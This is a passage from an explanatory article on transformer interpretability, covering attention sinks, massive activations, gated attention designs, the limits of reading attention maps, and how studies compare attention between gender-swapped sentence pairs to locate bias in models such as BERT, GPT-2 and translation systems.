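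In a causal model, a sink at the first position can't carry information about the rest of the text, because that position can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same marker, the sink's vector is the same every time. Even if that vector were longer, it would add only a constant multiplied by its attention weight.

That argument does not cover diffusion language models, which fill in many hidden words at once over several rounds and let each position attend in both directions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that the sinks in these models move between positions from round to round. In the model LLaDA, the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens had an average length of 2.36, against 7.60 for 10,000 other tokens. A sink with a value vector of average length and a weight of 0.8 would therefore contribute a vector of length 1.89 before the output matrix,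 while other tokens of average length could together contribute at most 1.52. The contribution of these sinks is therefore not negligible, even though their value vectors are short.

### Why models need idle heads

Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models benefit from heads that do almost nothing. Every attention layer mixes the vectors at different positions, and over many layers or a long text the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A sink limits this mixing. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning marker.

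Removing the marker may have effects besides removing the sink. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always first in the input, taking it away eliminated the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Because removing the marker can damage a model's predictions this badly, the Gemma experiment fits their explanation but does not isolate the sink as the cause.

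Their theory also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Their own models, with about 120 million parameters, had almost none when trained on 128 tokens at a time and many more when trained on longer texts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a different pattern in models with 7 billion parameters. Sinks were common even when training texts had at most 256 tokens, and became rare when training ignored predictions near the beginning of long texts. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads predict from nearby words. In both accounts, heads use the sink to keep out words they don't need, but the accounts differ on when models need this most.

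### Softmax or massive activations?

Sinks often occur with massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in the residual stream at a few positions. Sun and colleagues traced how one leads to the other. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward block in the second layer adds the enormous entries at the first position. They stay in the residual stream until a block near the end adds similar values with the opposite sign.

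Before each attention step, the model normalises each position's vector by dividing it by a measure of its length. At the first position, the enormous entries make up nearly all of that length, so the division shrinks the other entries almost to zero. The resulting vector is nearly the same for every text, so it produces nearly the same key, and heads can learn queries that match it. Which word comes first hardly matters, since in each of seven models at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed there.

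Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also look for the origin of sinks in these activations. They find that massive activations arise within a single layer, through its normalisation and feed-forward block, and that sinks appear in the next layer. Partly masking the affected dimensions before attention weakened the sinks. Fu and colleagues instead attribute sinks to the softmax, because its weights must add up to 1.

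Sun and colleagues trained new models with one change at a time, which helps separate these explanations. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Fixed squashing function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
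| Gate on each head, dependent on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Two of the changes removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks, so a model can form sinks without massive activations. The last change produced activations ten times larger than the baseline's and far fewer sinks. Massive activations thus seem to be how models with standard normalisation form sinks, rather than the reason sinks are needed.

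The softmax doesn't fully explain sinks either. The model with input-dependent gates still used it, but had few sinks because its heads had another way to switch off. Training also affects sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained tiny models of about one million parameters to find a value hidden in a text. Models that also had to predict every next token put 31.6% of their attention on the first position, compared with 4.9% for models trained only on the answer. The first figure is an average of three runs that ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so its exact size is unreliable. The direction of the difference makes sense, since a model that must predict at every position has many more occasions when a head has nothing useful to attend to.

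### What newer attention designs change

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gives each head a learned number $s$ and adds $e^s$ to the denominator of the softmax. The weights on the tokens can then add up to less than 1. In the earlier example "cats chase mice", the scores 2, 1 and 0 gave "chase" a weight of 0.67. With $s = 4$, its weight would be 0.11 and the three words' weights would add up to 0.17, with the remaining 0.83 assigned to no token.

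Qwen3-Next keeps the ordinary softmax but multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues reduced the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% by adding such gates to a 15-billion-parameter model. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their own tiny models, where the drop from 31.6% to 26.1% was well within the variation between runs. The gates in these models were still mostly open after a short training run.

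Gates make attention maps look cleaner, but they create a new way to misread them. If a head gives "waste" a weight of 0.9 and has a gate of 0.05, it passes on the word's value at an effective strength of only 0.045. The map leaves out the gate, so it doesn't show that the head is nearly idle, as a large weight on the first token would have in an older model. Idle heads are still common. Fu and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and in each of them some heads were consistently active while many others contributed little.

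Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, departs further from the original design. According to Rizwan and colleagues, only 24 of its 93 layers use gated softmax attention. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size, so they have no softmax weights to plot. An attention map of the model would omit about three-quarters of the layers that move information between positions.

### A position is more than its word

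Even when a position contributes a lot, the contribution may come from words at other positions, because each layer mixes content between positions. Suppose each layer replaced 10% of a position's content with material from elsewhere. After 12 layers, 28% of the original content would be left, not counting any that returned through other positions. Real layers add content rather than replace it, and the proportions vary, but the mixing accumulates in the same way.

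In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradient-based attribution to study this mixing. They found that self-attention strongly mixes a token's own contribution with that of its context, and that most of the added context came from nearby words. They could also recover a token's identity from its later vectors by applying a learned linear mapping and searching for the nearest match. Attention to "Colosseum" in a late layer may therefore still draw partly on the word itself.

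A single attention weight, drawn as a line on an attention map, covers only one step of a route that information can take through the model. At each layer, information either stays where it is or moves to a later position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so there are 167,960 routes from the first token of a ten-token text to the last, even if all the heads in a layer count as one. Barbero and colleagues put a bound on how sensitive one position is to another by multiplying the weights from successive layers along each route between them and adding up the results.

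### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues also found that a head's output often doesn't determine its attention weights. For example, if four positions have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) both give an output of (0.5, 0.5). The first set puts most of the weight on the first two words and the second puts it on the last two, but later parts of the model receive the same vector either way.

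In longer texts, more than one set of attention weights can always produce the same output. In GPT-2 small, each value vector has 64 entries (768 divided among 12 heads), so a head's output at each position also has 64. An alternative set of weights has to reproduce those 64 numbers and add up to 1, which makes 65 conditions. When a position can attend to more than 65 tokens, there are more weights than conditions, so an alternative always exists. With 122 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 57 independent ways without changing the output. A short sentence such as "the nurse said she" usually has too few tokens for this to happen.

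This result is stricter than Jain and Wallace's, whose altered weights left the final prediction nearly unchanged but could change the vector behind it. But it is open to a similar objection, because the model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights, not how it computes them from queries and keys. When that computation is included, whether the weights are unique depends strongly on the number of dimensions in the key vector. Keys with fewer dimensions restrict the patterns a head can produce, which rules out some of the alternatives.

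Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect and calling the rest "effective attention". Kobayashi and colleagues objected that this treats a weight as either cancelled or not, and ignores how long the vectors are. In the opening example, this correction could leave the weights of both the comma and "waste" unchanged.

### What never passes through attention

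Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a position keeps its own content even without attending to itself. If every head at the position of "Colosseum" gave that position a weight near zero, information about the word would still reach the next layer. The weight a position gives itself is therefore a poor measure of how much of its own content it keeps.

Feed-forward blocks can then transform that content, and attention maps don't show this. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B are an extreme case. One block creates them and a later block cancels them. In between, a typical block adds values to the affected entries that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than those already there.

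Just before the unembedding, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream by dividing it by its standard deviation, so a head's effect on the logits also depends on what all the other components have written to the stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared a common estimate of each head's direct effect, which keeps the divisor fixed, with the change they got by subtracting the head's output and recalculating the divisor. Over 1,000 texts, the average error of the estimate was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without this kind of normalisation, the error was zero.

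### Averaging over heads

People who want one map instead of 144 often average the weights of several heads, which can hide the head that matters. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads. If 31 of them attend almost entirely to the first token and one gives "Colosseum" a weight of 0.9, the average weight on "Colosseum" is only about 0.03. The word then looks unimportant on the average map, even if that one head supplies the information for the answer.

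Averaging heads into one map can also hide differences between them. If one head gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1 while another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, as if the layer did not distinguish between the names, even though the two heads may use them for different purposes. Kobayashi and colleagues saw a similar split between layers of their translation model. When the model had just written "a" and was about to write "student", early layers attended to the German word "ein" and later layers to "Schüler". An average over those layers would mix the word the model had just translated with the one it was about to translate.

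In other cases, heads give a word similar weights but have opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose two heads each give "Mary" a weight of 0.8, but one raises the logit of "Mary" by 2 and the other lowers it by 2. Their average attention to "Mary" is still 0.8, but together they leave its logit unchanged. Wang and colleagues found opposing heads like these in GPT-2 small, where some copied the name they attended to into the prediction and others made that name a less likely prediction.

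Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this error within a layer by adding up the vectors that all the heads take from a position before they measure the length:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_h a^{h}_{ij}\, f^{h}(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

If two heads in the same layer write exactly opposite vectors, the formula correctly adds them to zero. But it covers only one layer, so it does not account for a head in layer 11 that cancels what a head in layer 9 wrote.

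## How is attention compared between sentences that differ only in gender?

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are identical except for one controlled change, such as "she" in place of "he". Researchers often use such pairs to check a model's output for bias. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (Nemani, Joel and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version, in which they swap the gendered words in a test set and measure how much the model's accuracy changes. This can show that gender affects the answers, but not which parts of the model are involved. To look for those parts, some researchers run a model on both sentences of a pair and compare the attention weights.

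*Bias A-head?* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attention weight changes between the two sentences, and not its size in one of them, because a model may need that weight whether or not it has learned a stereotype. Suppose a head in BERT has a weight of 0.3 from "nurse" to "she" in "The nurse said she was tired". Any model has to connect these two words to work out who was tired, even if it has learned no stereotype about nurses. If the weight falls to 0.1 when "she" becomes "he", the head treats the two sentences differently, and only the pronoun has changed.

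### The procedure

1. Choose a pair in which only the gender changes. All words that refer to the same person have to change together, so "she hurt her arm" becomes "he hurt his arm". English makes this harder to automate, because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his".
2. Check that both versions split into the same number of tokens. If one version has an extra token, every later position moves by one, and a head that attends by distance will change for that reason alone. "He" and "she" rarely cause this problem, but names often do.
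3. Choose the two positions and the direction. The weight from "nurse" to "she" is a different number from the weight from "she" to "nurse". In GPT-2, only the weight from the later word to the earlier one is available.
4. Choose the layer and head before looking at the weights, or else examine all of them. When using someone else's results, check how they number the heads. Yang and colleagues count from 1, so their head 9-12 is head 8-11 for anyone who counts from 0.
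5. Run the model on both versions and extract the weight. If the attending word has several tokens, average over them, because each token distributes a total of 1. If the attended word has several tokens, add up their weights, because each holds part of the word's share.
6. Subtract one version's weight from the other's.
7. Repeat this for many pairs, with different sentences and occupations, and average the differences.
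8. Test whether the average could be due to chance.

The usual test for the last step is a paired t-test. With $\bar{d}$ for the average difference, $s$ for the standard deviation of the differences and $N$ for the number of pairs, it computes

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s / \sqrt{N}}$$

With a few hundred pairs, chance alone would produce a $t$ above about 2 or below about −2 roughly one time in twenty. A model with 144 heads would therefore have about seven "significant" heads even if gender affected none of them, so testing every head requires a stricter threshold.

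The subtraction can also mislead, because attention weights are shares of a fixed total. Suppose a head in GPT-2 gives "doctor" and "nurse" 0.2 each when updating "he", and 0.4 each when updating "she". The weight on "nurse" has doubled, but the two occupations still get equal weight in each sentence. The extra weight came from other tokens, perhaps a sink at the first token. Comparing the two occupations within each sentence first avoids this mistake. Suppose instead that the head gives "nurse" 0.4 and "doctor" 0.2 when updating "she", but 0.25 and 0.35 when updating "he". The weight on "nurse" minus the weight on "doctor" is then 0.2 for "she" and −0.1 for "he", so the pronoun changes the difference by 0.3.

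### One pair in GPT-2

Jesse Vig's *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* makes an early comparison of this kind. Vig gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question." followed by either "She" or "He", and let it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. After "She", the model wrote that she said, "I'm not sure what you're talking about," which sounds like the nurse answering the doctor. After "He", it wrote "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which makes "He" the doctor.

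Vig then found a head that seems to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In the drawing of this head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig concludes that the model may encode gender bias and that this head is a possible source of it.

This comparison is unusually clean because GPT-2 is causal and the pronoun comes last, so everything the model computes at "doctor" and "nurse", including their keys, is identical in both runs. The change in attention must therefore come from what the model computes at the pronoun, mostly its query. In BERT, an earlier layer could already have added information about the pronoun to the representation of "nurse", so the key for "nurse" could also differ between the two runs.

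But Vig's example is a single pair, and with 144 heads, a few could show such a pattern on one sentence by accident. In both sentences, the doctor asks and the nurse is asked, so a head that links "He" to the person asking and "She" to the person being asked would give the same picture without distinguishing between the occupations. To separate these possibilities, one could add the sentence "The nurse asked the doctor a question." A head that follows occupation would still attend from "She" to "nurse", even though the nurse is now asking. Vig and other researchers later tested GPT-2's heads by intervening on them, which is a stronger test than either picture.

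### Sixty thousand sentences in BERT

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) worked on a much larger scale in *Detecting Gender Bias in Transformer-based Models*. They searched more than two million sentences from Wikipedia, part of BERT's training data, and found 60,548 that contained a male pronoun, a female pronoun and an occupation. One begins "She accompanied him on stage" and later includes the fact that she became a nurse in 1939.

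Because each sentence contains both pronouns, Li and colleagues could compare the two within a single run. They took the attention weights from the occupation and added them up separately for the male and the female pronouns. If $k$ is the position of the occupation, and $M$ and $F$ are the sets of positions with male and female pronouns, the male and female tendencies are

$$T_m = \sum_{i \in M} a_{ki}, \qquad T_f = \sum_{j \in F} a_{kj}$$

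If the sentence names several occupations, $k$ is the position of the last one. Li and colleagues then divide both tendencies by their combined length and subtract:

$$b = \frac{T_m}{\sqrt{T_m^2 + T_f^2}} - \frac{T_f}{\sqrt{T_m^2 + T_f^2}}$$

Suppose "nurse" has a weight of 0.03 on "him" and 0.04 on "she". The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.05, so the normalised weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and $b$ is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A negative $b$ means that the occupation attends more to the female pronoun.

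The value of $b$ depends only on the ratio of the two tendencies, so it doesn't change with the amount of attention a sink absorbs. The disadvantage is that weights of 0.0003 and 0.0004 also give −0.2, although a head with such small weights takes almost nothing from either pronoun.

A difference within one sentence could easily be due to position. In the example, "him" is two words closer to "nurse" than "She" is, and a head that prefers nearby words would attend more to "him" whatever its gender. Li and colleagues therefore swap the pronouns, so that the sentence begins "He accompanied her on stage", compute the difference again as $b'$, and multiply the two results:

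$$D = b \cdot b'$$

If the head attends more to the female pronoun in both versions, $b$ and $b'$ might both be −0.2. Their product is +0.04, and Li and colleagues count any positive product as bias. If the head attends more to the nearer pronoun, $b$ might be +0.2, because that pronoun is male in the first version, and $b'$ might be −0.2, because it is female in the second. The product is −0.04, which they don't count as bias. Similarly, if a sentence has two male pronouns and one female one, the swap reverses the counts, so a difference in attention caused only by the counts also changes sign and isn't counted as bias.

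To see what the product measures, split $b$ into a part $g$ that depends on gender and a part $p$ that depends on position. Swapping the pronouns leaves $g$ as it was and reverses the sign of $p$. If the two parts simply add up, which is only approximately true, then

$$D = (g + p)(g - p) = g^2 - p^2$$

So $D$ is positive when gender has a larger effect than position and negative when it has a smaller one. Gender can still have an effect when $D$ is negative. With $g = -0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, the two differences are 0.1 and −0.5 and their product is −0.05, yet the preference for the female pronoun is as strong as in the example that counted as biased.

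Squaring $g$ also removes its sign. A head in which "nurse" favours "he" gets the same score as one in which it favours "she", so opposite preferences add up instead of cancelling when the scores are averaged over many sentences. A positive average for the 60,548 sentences therefore doesn't show whether the preferences match the usual stereotypes. The average of $b$ and $b'$ would have been more informative, because it removes $p$ and keeps the sign of $g$. It is −0.2 in both of the examples with a preference for the female pronoun.

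### What the detectors in BERT measured

Li and colleagues calculated $D$ at many points in BERT to find where the bias arises. They placed one "detector" after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and five more in each of the 12 layers, after the queries, keys, values, weighted sum of the values, and final output.

These detectors did not read BERT's own attention weights. Each one took the vectors at its point in the model and ran a new attention calculation on them, with identity matrices in place of the learned query, key and value matrices. An identity matrix leaves a vector unchanged, so the score between two positions was simply the dot product of their vectors:

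$$a^{\text{detector}}_{kj} = \frac{\exp\left(x_k \cdot x_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(x_k \cdot x_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $x_k$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the occupation and the pronoun, and $d$ is their length within one head. The detector after the queries compares the query of "nurse" with the query of "she", whereas BERT compares the query of "nurse" with the *key* of "she", which can give a quite different result. So the detectors measured how similar the vectors for the occupation and the pronouns are at each point.

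The queries and keys had the highest average $D$, and the values had a much lower average. The average was negative after the weighted sum of the values and rose again at the layer's output. Li and colleagues conclude that the query and key matrices introduce much more gender bias than the rest of the model, and that the weighted sum reduces it.

Neither conclusion follows from the scores. A higher $D$ after the queries shows that gender matters more, relative to position, to how similar two queries are. It is weak evidence about the attention weights, which depend on both queries and keys. The negative average after the weighted sum may mean only that position matters more there. That would be unsurprising, since the weighted sum mixes content between positions, and a head that mixes mainly neighbouring words would make those words more alike.

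The finding has nonetheless spread as a claim about BERT's attention. Nemani and colleagues repeat it in their survey and say the method modifies the attention module, but don't discuss how this affects the result.

### Selecting heads by a separate measure

Yang and colleagues used a model's actual attention weights, and they selected the heads by a measure that doesn't involve those weights. The measure builds on the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which checks whether a model's vectors for stereotyped words lie closer to the vectors for one group than to those for another. For a word $w$ such as "emotional", the association is

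$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The set $A$ contains feminine words such as "she" and "woman", and $B$ contains masculine ones. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If "emotional" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the feminine words and 0.4 with the masculine ones, its association is 0.1. SEAT takes the average association of the words stereotyped as feminine, subtracts the average for the words stereotyped as masculine, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the associations of all the stereotyped words. Yang and colleagues used 222 pairs of gendered words and 84 stereotyped words, with vectors from the last layer of the model. The absolute SEAT score was 1.35 for BERT and 0.351 for GPT-2 small, where 0 would mean no difference.

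To find out how much each head contributes, they multiplied its output by a number $m$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 if the head is switched off. A head's score is the gradient of the absolute SEAT score with respect to this number:

$$\text{score}_{h} = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_{h}}$$

A positive score means that slightly reducing the head's output would bring SEAT closer to zero. If the score is 0.05, reducing the output by 10% should lower SEAT by about 0.005. Yang and colleagues also use the sign of the score to predict what would happen if the head were removed completely. That prediction is less certain, because a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and other parts of the model may respond differently to a large one.

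They call a head "biased" if its score is positive. Most scores in both models were close to zero, and a few were much higher. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023) report that 45 of BERT's 144 heads had a positive score. Because any positive score counts, the label covers many heads with almost no effect on SEAT. Li and colleagues use "biased heads" differently, to mean heads with a positive $D$.

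### "Women are emotional" and "men are emotional"

Yang and colleagues next tested whether the attention weights of the heads with positive SEAT gradients respond to stereotypes. They reasoned that replacing "women" with "men" in "women are emotional" should hardly affect the weight from "emotional" to the gendered word, because the sentence structure stays the same. If a head's weight is higher for "women" than for "men", they take this as a sign that the head encodes the stereotype, though the weights could differ for other reasons, such as how often each word occurs in the training data.

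In one BERT head with a positive SEAT gradient, the score was 0.0167 for "women" and 0.0073 for "men". In a randomly chosen head without a positive gradient, the score barely changed. Yang and colleagues calculated these scores by leaving out BERT's special markers and the punctuation, then rescaling the remaining attention weights so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. A word's score can therefore change even when its raw weight doesn't. If the smallest weight is 0, a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.02 when the largest is 0.5, but 0.0125 when the largest is 0.8. The drop from 0.0167 to 0.0073 may partly reflect a change in the weight on some other word.

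For the main test, they collected sentences from the Reddit forum r/TheRedPill, each with exactly one gendered word and one word associated with it by a stereotype about women or men. They replaced the gendered word with its counterpart, then subtracted the attention weight from the stereotyped word to the gendered word in the changed sentence from the same weight in the original. A positive difference means that the stereotyped word attended more to the gendered word that fits the stereotype. They had calculated the SEAT gradients on news commentaries, so the sentences used to test the heads were different from those used to select them.

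They did the same for race with BERT, using three pairs of racial terms and ten stereotyped words. One comparison replaces "black" with "white" in a sentence that contains "criminal". The table shows the results, with $N = 500$ in each test.

| Model and stereotype | Heads with a positive SEAT gradient | Heads with a negative SEAT gradient |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | t = 3.182, p < 0.001 | t = −1.478, p = 0.93 |
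| GPT-2, gender | t = 2.897, p < 0.005 | t = 0.213, p = 0.42 |
| BERT, race | t = 2.324, p < 0.05 | t = −0.107, p = 0.54 |

In all three cases, the heads with positive gradients attended significantly more to the word that fits the stereotype, while the other heads showed no significant change. But the effects are small. Dividing $t$ by the square root of $N$ gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations, which is 0.14 for BERT and gender, 0.13 for GPT-2 and 0.10 for race. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.14 means that the weight was higher in the stereotypical version for about 56% of the pairs and lower for 44%. The example in which the score more than doubled is not typical of the pairs.

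The tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only larger weights in the stereotypical version. This matters little for the heads with positive gradients, since all three results would also be significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. It matters more for the comparison group, BERT's other heads. Their $t$ for gender was −1.478, meaning that they attended somewhat more to the word that goes against the stereotype. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.14 instead of 0.93, which could be mistaken for a complete absence of change.

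In their introduction, Yang and colleagues say that the change was significantly greater in the biased heads than in the normal ones. But each test they report compares one group's change with zero, not with the other group's change. One result can be significant and the other not, even when the two changes are nearly the same size.

We can roughly compare the two groups of heads using the published numbers if we assume that the groups have equal standard errors and vary independently. Subtracting one $t$ from the other and dividing by the square root of 2 gives about 3.3 for BERT and gender, 1.9 for GPT-2 and 1.7 for race. Under these assumptions, the two groups clearly differ for gender in BERT, but the other two comparisons fall just short of the usual two-tailed threshold of 1.96. The true values could be higher or lower, particularly if both groups processed the same sentences. A direct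 test would take the difference between the two groups' changes for each sentence.

Yang and colleagues also pooled the heads within each group, so it is unclear whether many heads shifted a little or a few shifted a lot. The most strongly scored heads may behave very differently from the rest. Yang and colleagues computed SEAT scores for two larger models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (0.27) and its chat version (0.18), but reported no paired attention test for either. In a separate experiment, they masked some of the BERT heads, which tests the heads' effect on the model directly.

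### Pairs that the model translates correctly

None of these comparisons checks whether the model handled gender correctly in the sentences being compared. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) added this check by studying translation from English to Italian, where most names of professions have a masculine and a feminine form. In one pair of sentences, an analyst consulted with the librarian because "she" or "he" knows a lot about books. The correct translation of "the librarian" is *la bibliotecaria* with "she" and *il bibliotecario* with "he".

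They tested three translation models and counted how often each one got both sentences of a pair right. OPUS-MT did so 6.1% of the time, NLLB-200 30.2% and mBART 38.5%. The models were much more accurate on single sentences. OPUS-MT, for example, got 55.7% of the sentences that fit a stereotype right and 34.2% of those that go against one. If these figures cover the same pairs, it got exactly one of the two sentences right in about 78% of them, which is what happens when a model assigns the profession a gender without using the pronoun.

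Manna and colleagues then measured attention only in the pairs that a model had translated correctly, since it must have used the pronoun in those cases. They took the weight from the profession to the pronoun in the encoder, the part of a translation model that processes the English sentence. The decoder, which generates the Italian sentence, produces the profession before the clause with the pronoun, so it can't attend from the profession to a translated pronoun.

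To choose which heads to examine, they used a simple baseline. The sentences average about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word about 0.08, and a head well above this value might be important for gender. The baseline is crude because many heads put most of their attention on a sink. If the sink receives 0.8, the other twelve words average about 0.017 each, so a pronoun with 0.05 would have three times an even share of the remaining attention but still fall below the baseline.

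A single head in layer 2 stood out in OPUS-MT, while the other two models each had at least two such heads, in deeper layers. Female pronouns tended to receive strong attention from a few heads, while attention to male pronouns was weaker and more spread out, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. Manna and colleagues caution that this contrast may not be due to gender alone. In 82% of the pairs that OPUS-MT translated correctly, the profession is associated with women, so the female pronoun usually fits the stereotype and the male one usually doesn't. They also say their results do not establish a causal link between the attention weights and the translations.

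A follow-up study, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), applied the method to Llama 2 and two models derived from it, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. These models have no separate encoder, and the English profession comes before the pronoun, so the study measured attention from the translated profession back to the English pronoun. Averaged over 195 pairs with a female pronoun, the weight in head 10 of layer 15 was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Attention in this head therefore rose by about half from Llama 2 to TowerBase, without a comparable drop in the tendency to assume a masculine form. That tendency fell most sharply with TowerInstruct, after training to follow instructions, although attention rose much less at that step.

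## What does a difference in attention show about bias?

Suppose a head in BERT attends more from "nurse" to "she" than to "he", and the difference holds across several hundred pairs of sentences. This shows that the head's weights respond to the swapped pronoun in sentences of that kind. Calling the difference a stereotype makes the larger claim that the weights respond to the combination of gender and occupation because the model associates nurses with women. At least five other explanations could account for the same measurement, and each needs its own control.

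### More weight on "she" from every word

A head may give more weight to "she" than to "he" whatever the occupation. If the weights from "nurse" are 0.04 for "she" and 0.03 for "he", they look like a stereotype about nurses. If the weights from "engineer" are also 0.04 and 0.03, there is no stereotype. The control is a difference of differences:

$$\Delta = (a_{\text{nurse, she}} - a_{\text{nurse, he}}) - (a_{\text{engineer, she}} - a_{\text{engineer, he}})$$

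In this example, $\Delta$ is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If "engineer" instead had a weight of 0.03 on "she" and 0.04 on "he", $\Delta$ would be 0.02, which is what a stereotype would produce.

Subtracting raw weights can mislead when one occupation gives more weight to all pronouns. If "nurse" gives 0.08 to "she" and 0.06 to "he", while "engineer" gives 0.04 and 0.03, then $\Delta$ is 0.01, even though "she" gets a third more than "he" in both cases. Taking the logarithm of each weight before subtracting compares ratios instead, which makes the result zero. Using many occupations also helps, because "nurse" and "engineer" differ in more than their stereotypes. A researcher can then check whether the extra weight on "she" grows with the share of women in each occupation.

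### A change elsewhere in the softmax

Suppose a head in GPT-2 is updating a pronoun, and the only earlier positions that matter are "nurse", with a score of 1, and a sink, with a score of 2. If a different pronoun raises the sink's score to 3, the weight on "nurse" falls from 0.27 to 0.12, even though the score for "nurse" is still 1.

The control is to compare the scores before the softmax. A single score isn't enough, because the new pronoun may raise or lower all the scores together, which changes no weight at all. It is safer to compare the scores of two words in the same sentence. If $z$ stands for a scaled score and $i$ for the position of the pronoun, then

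$$z_{i,\text{nurse}} - z_{i,\text{doctor}} = \ln \frac{a_{i,\text{nurse}}}{a_{i,\text{doctor}}}$$

This equation no longer includes the sink, so a researcher can calculate the difference from the weights alone and check whether it changes with the pronoun.

The fall from 0.27 to 0.12 is real, and the head does pass on less from "nurse". But it would also pass on less from "doctor" or any other word, so the fall doesn't show anything about how the model represents nurses.

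### When the model needs gender

In "The nurse thanked the king because she was kind", "she" can only refer to the nurse, but "he" in its place could refer to either person. A model that interprets the sentence correctly should process the two pronouns differently, so a difference in a head's attention may come from resolving the pronoun rather than from gender bias.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, separate factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("sister", "she"), from stereotypical gender ("nurse"). For each kind, they searched Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B for the smallest circuit (a set of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks) that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour on a task. They then tried each circuit on other tasks. In Llama, the circuit for prompts like "The nurse identifies as", where the stereotypical answer is "female", fully reproduced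 the model's behaviour on prompts like "She identifies as".

Some of this overlap may come from components that any such prompt needs, such as those that recognise that a word for a gender should come next. Circuits for naming a gender accounted for somewhat more of the behaviour on other prompts of that type (77% on average) than on prompts that ask for a pronoun (73%). The neurons overlap too. When Veloso and Schütze switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers, Llama's average probability for the expected word fell from 68% to 47% on stereotypical prompts and from 91% to 80% on factual ones.

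A researcher can control for legitimate uses of gender by choosing sentences in which the pronoun refers to the same person whether it is "he" or "she", such as "The nurse said she was tired", and adding versions with "sister" or "brother" in place of the occupation. Suppose a head links "she" to "nurse" as strongly as to "sister". The model then treats nurses as female, but the head is matching gender correctly, and the stereotype is in the vector the head receives at "nurse". Removing the head would damage both the correct link and the stereotyped one.

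### Faulty pairs

Errors in the swap can look like bias. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) used a dictionary to swap gendered words automatically, then checked 500 of the resulting texts by hand and found 22 (4.4%) incorrect. Even a low error rate can matter because attention differences are often tiny. If those 22 pairs each changed a weight by 0.05 in the same direction and the other 478 changed nothing, the average difference would be 0.0022, which a researcher could easily mistake for a small, consistent bias.

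Better rules can prevent some of these errors. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes "her" to "him" after verbs like "gave" and to "his" in most other places. It leaves phrases such as "Black Friday" and "white wine" alone when it swaps racial terms. Its rules still fail on rare constructions, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs.

Other swaps are grammatical but odd. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge the urgency of emergency patients, excludes cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints from its pairs, because changing the patient's gender would make them implausible. An attention head that responds differently to a pregnant man may be responding to unusual text rather than to gender.

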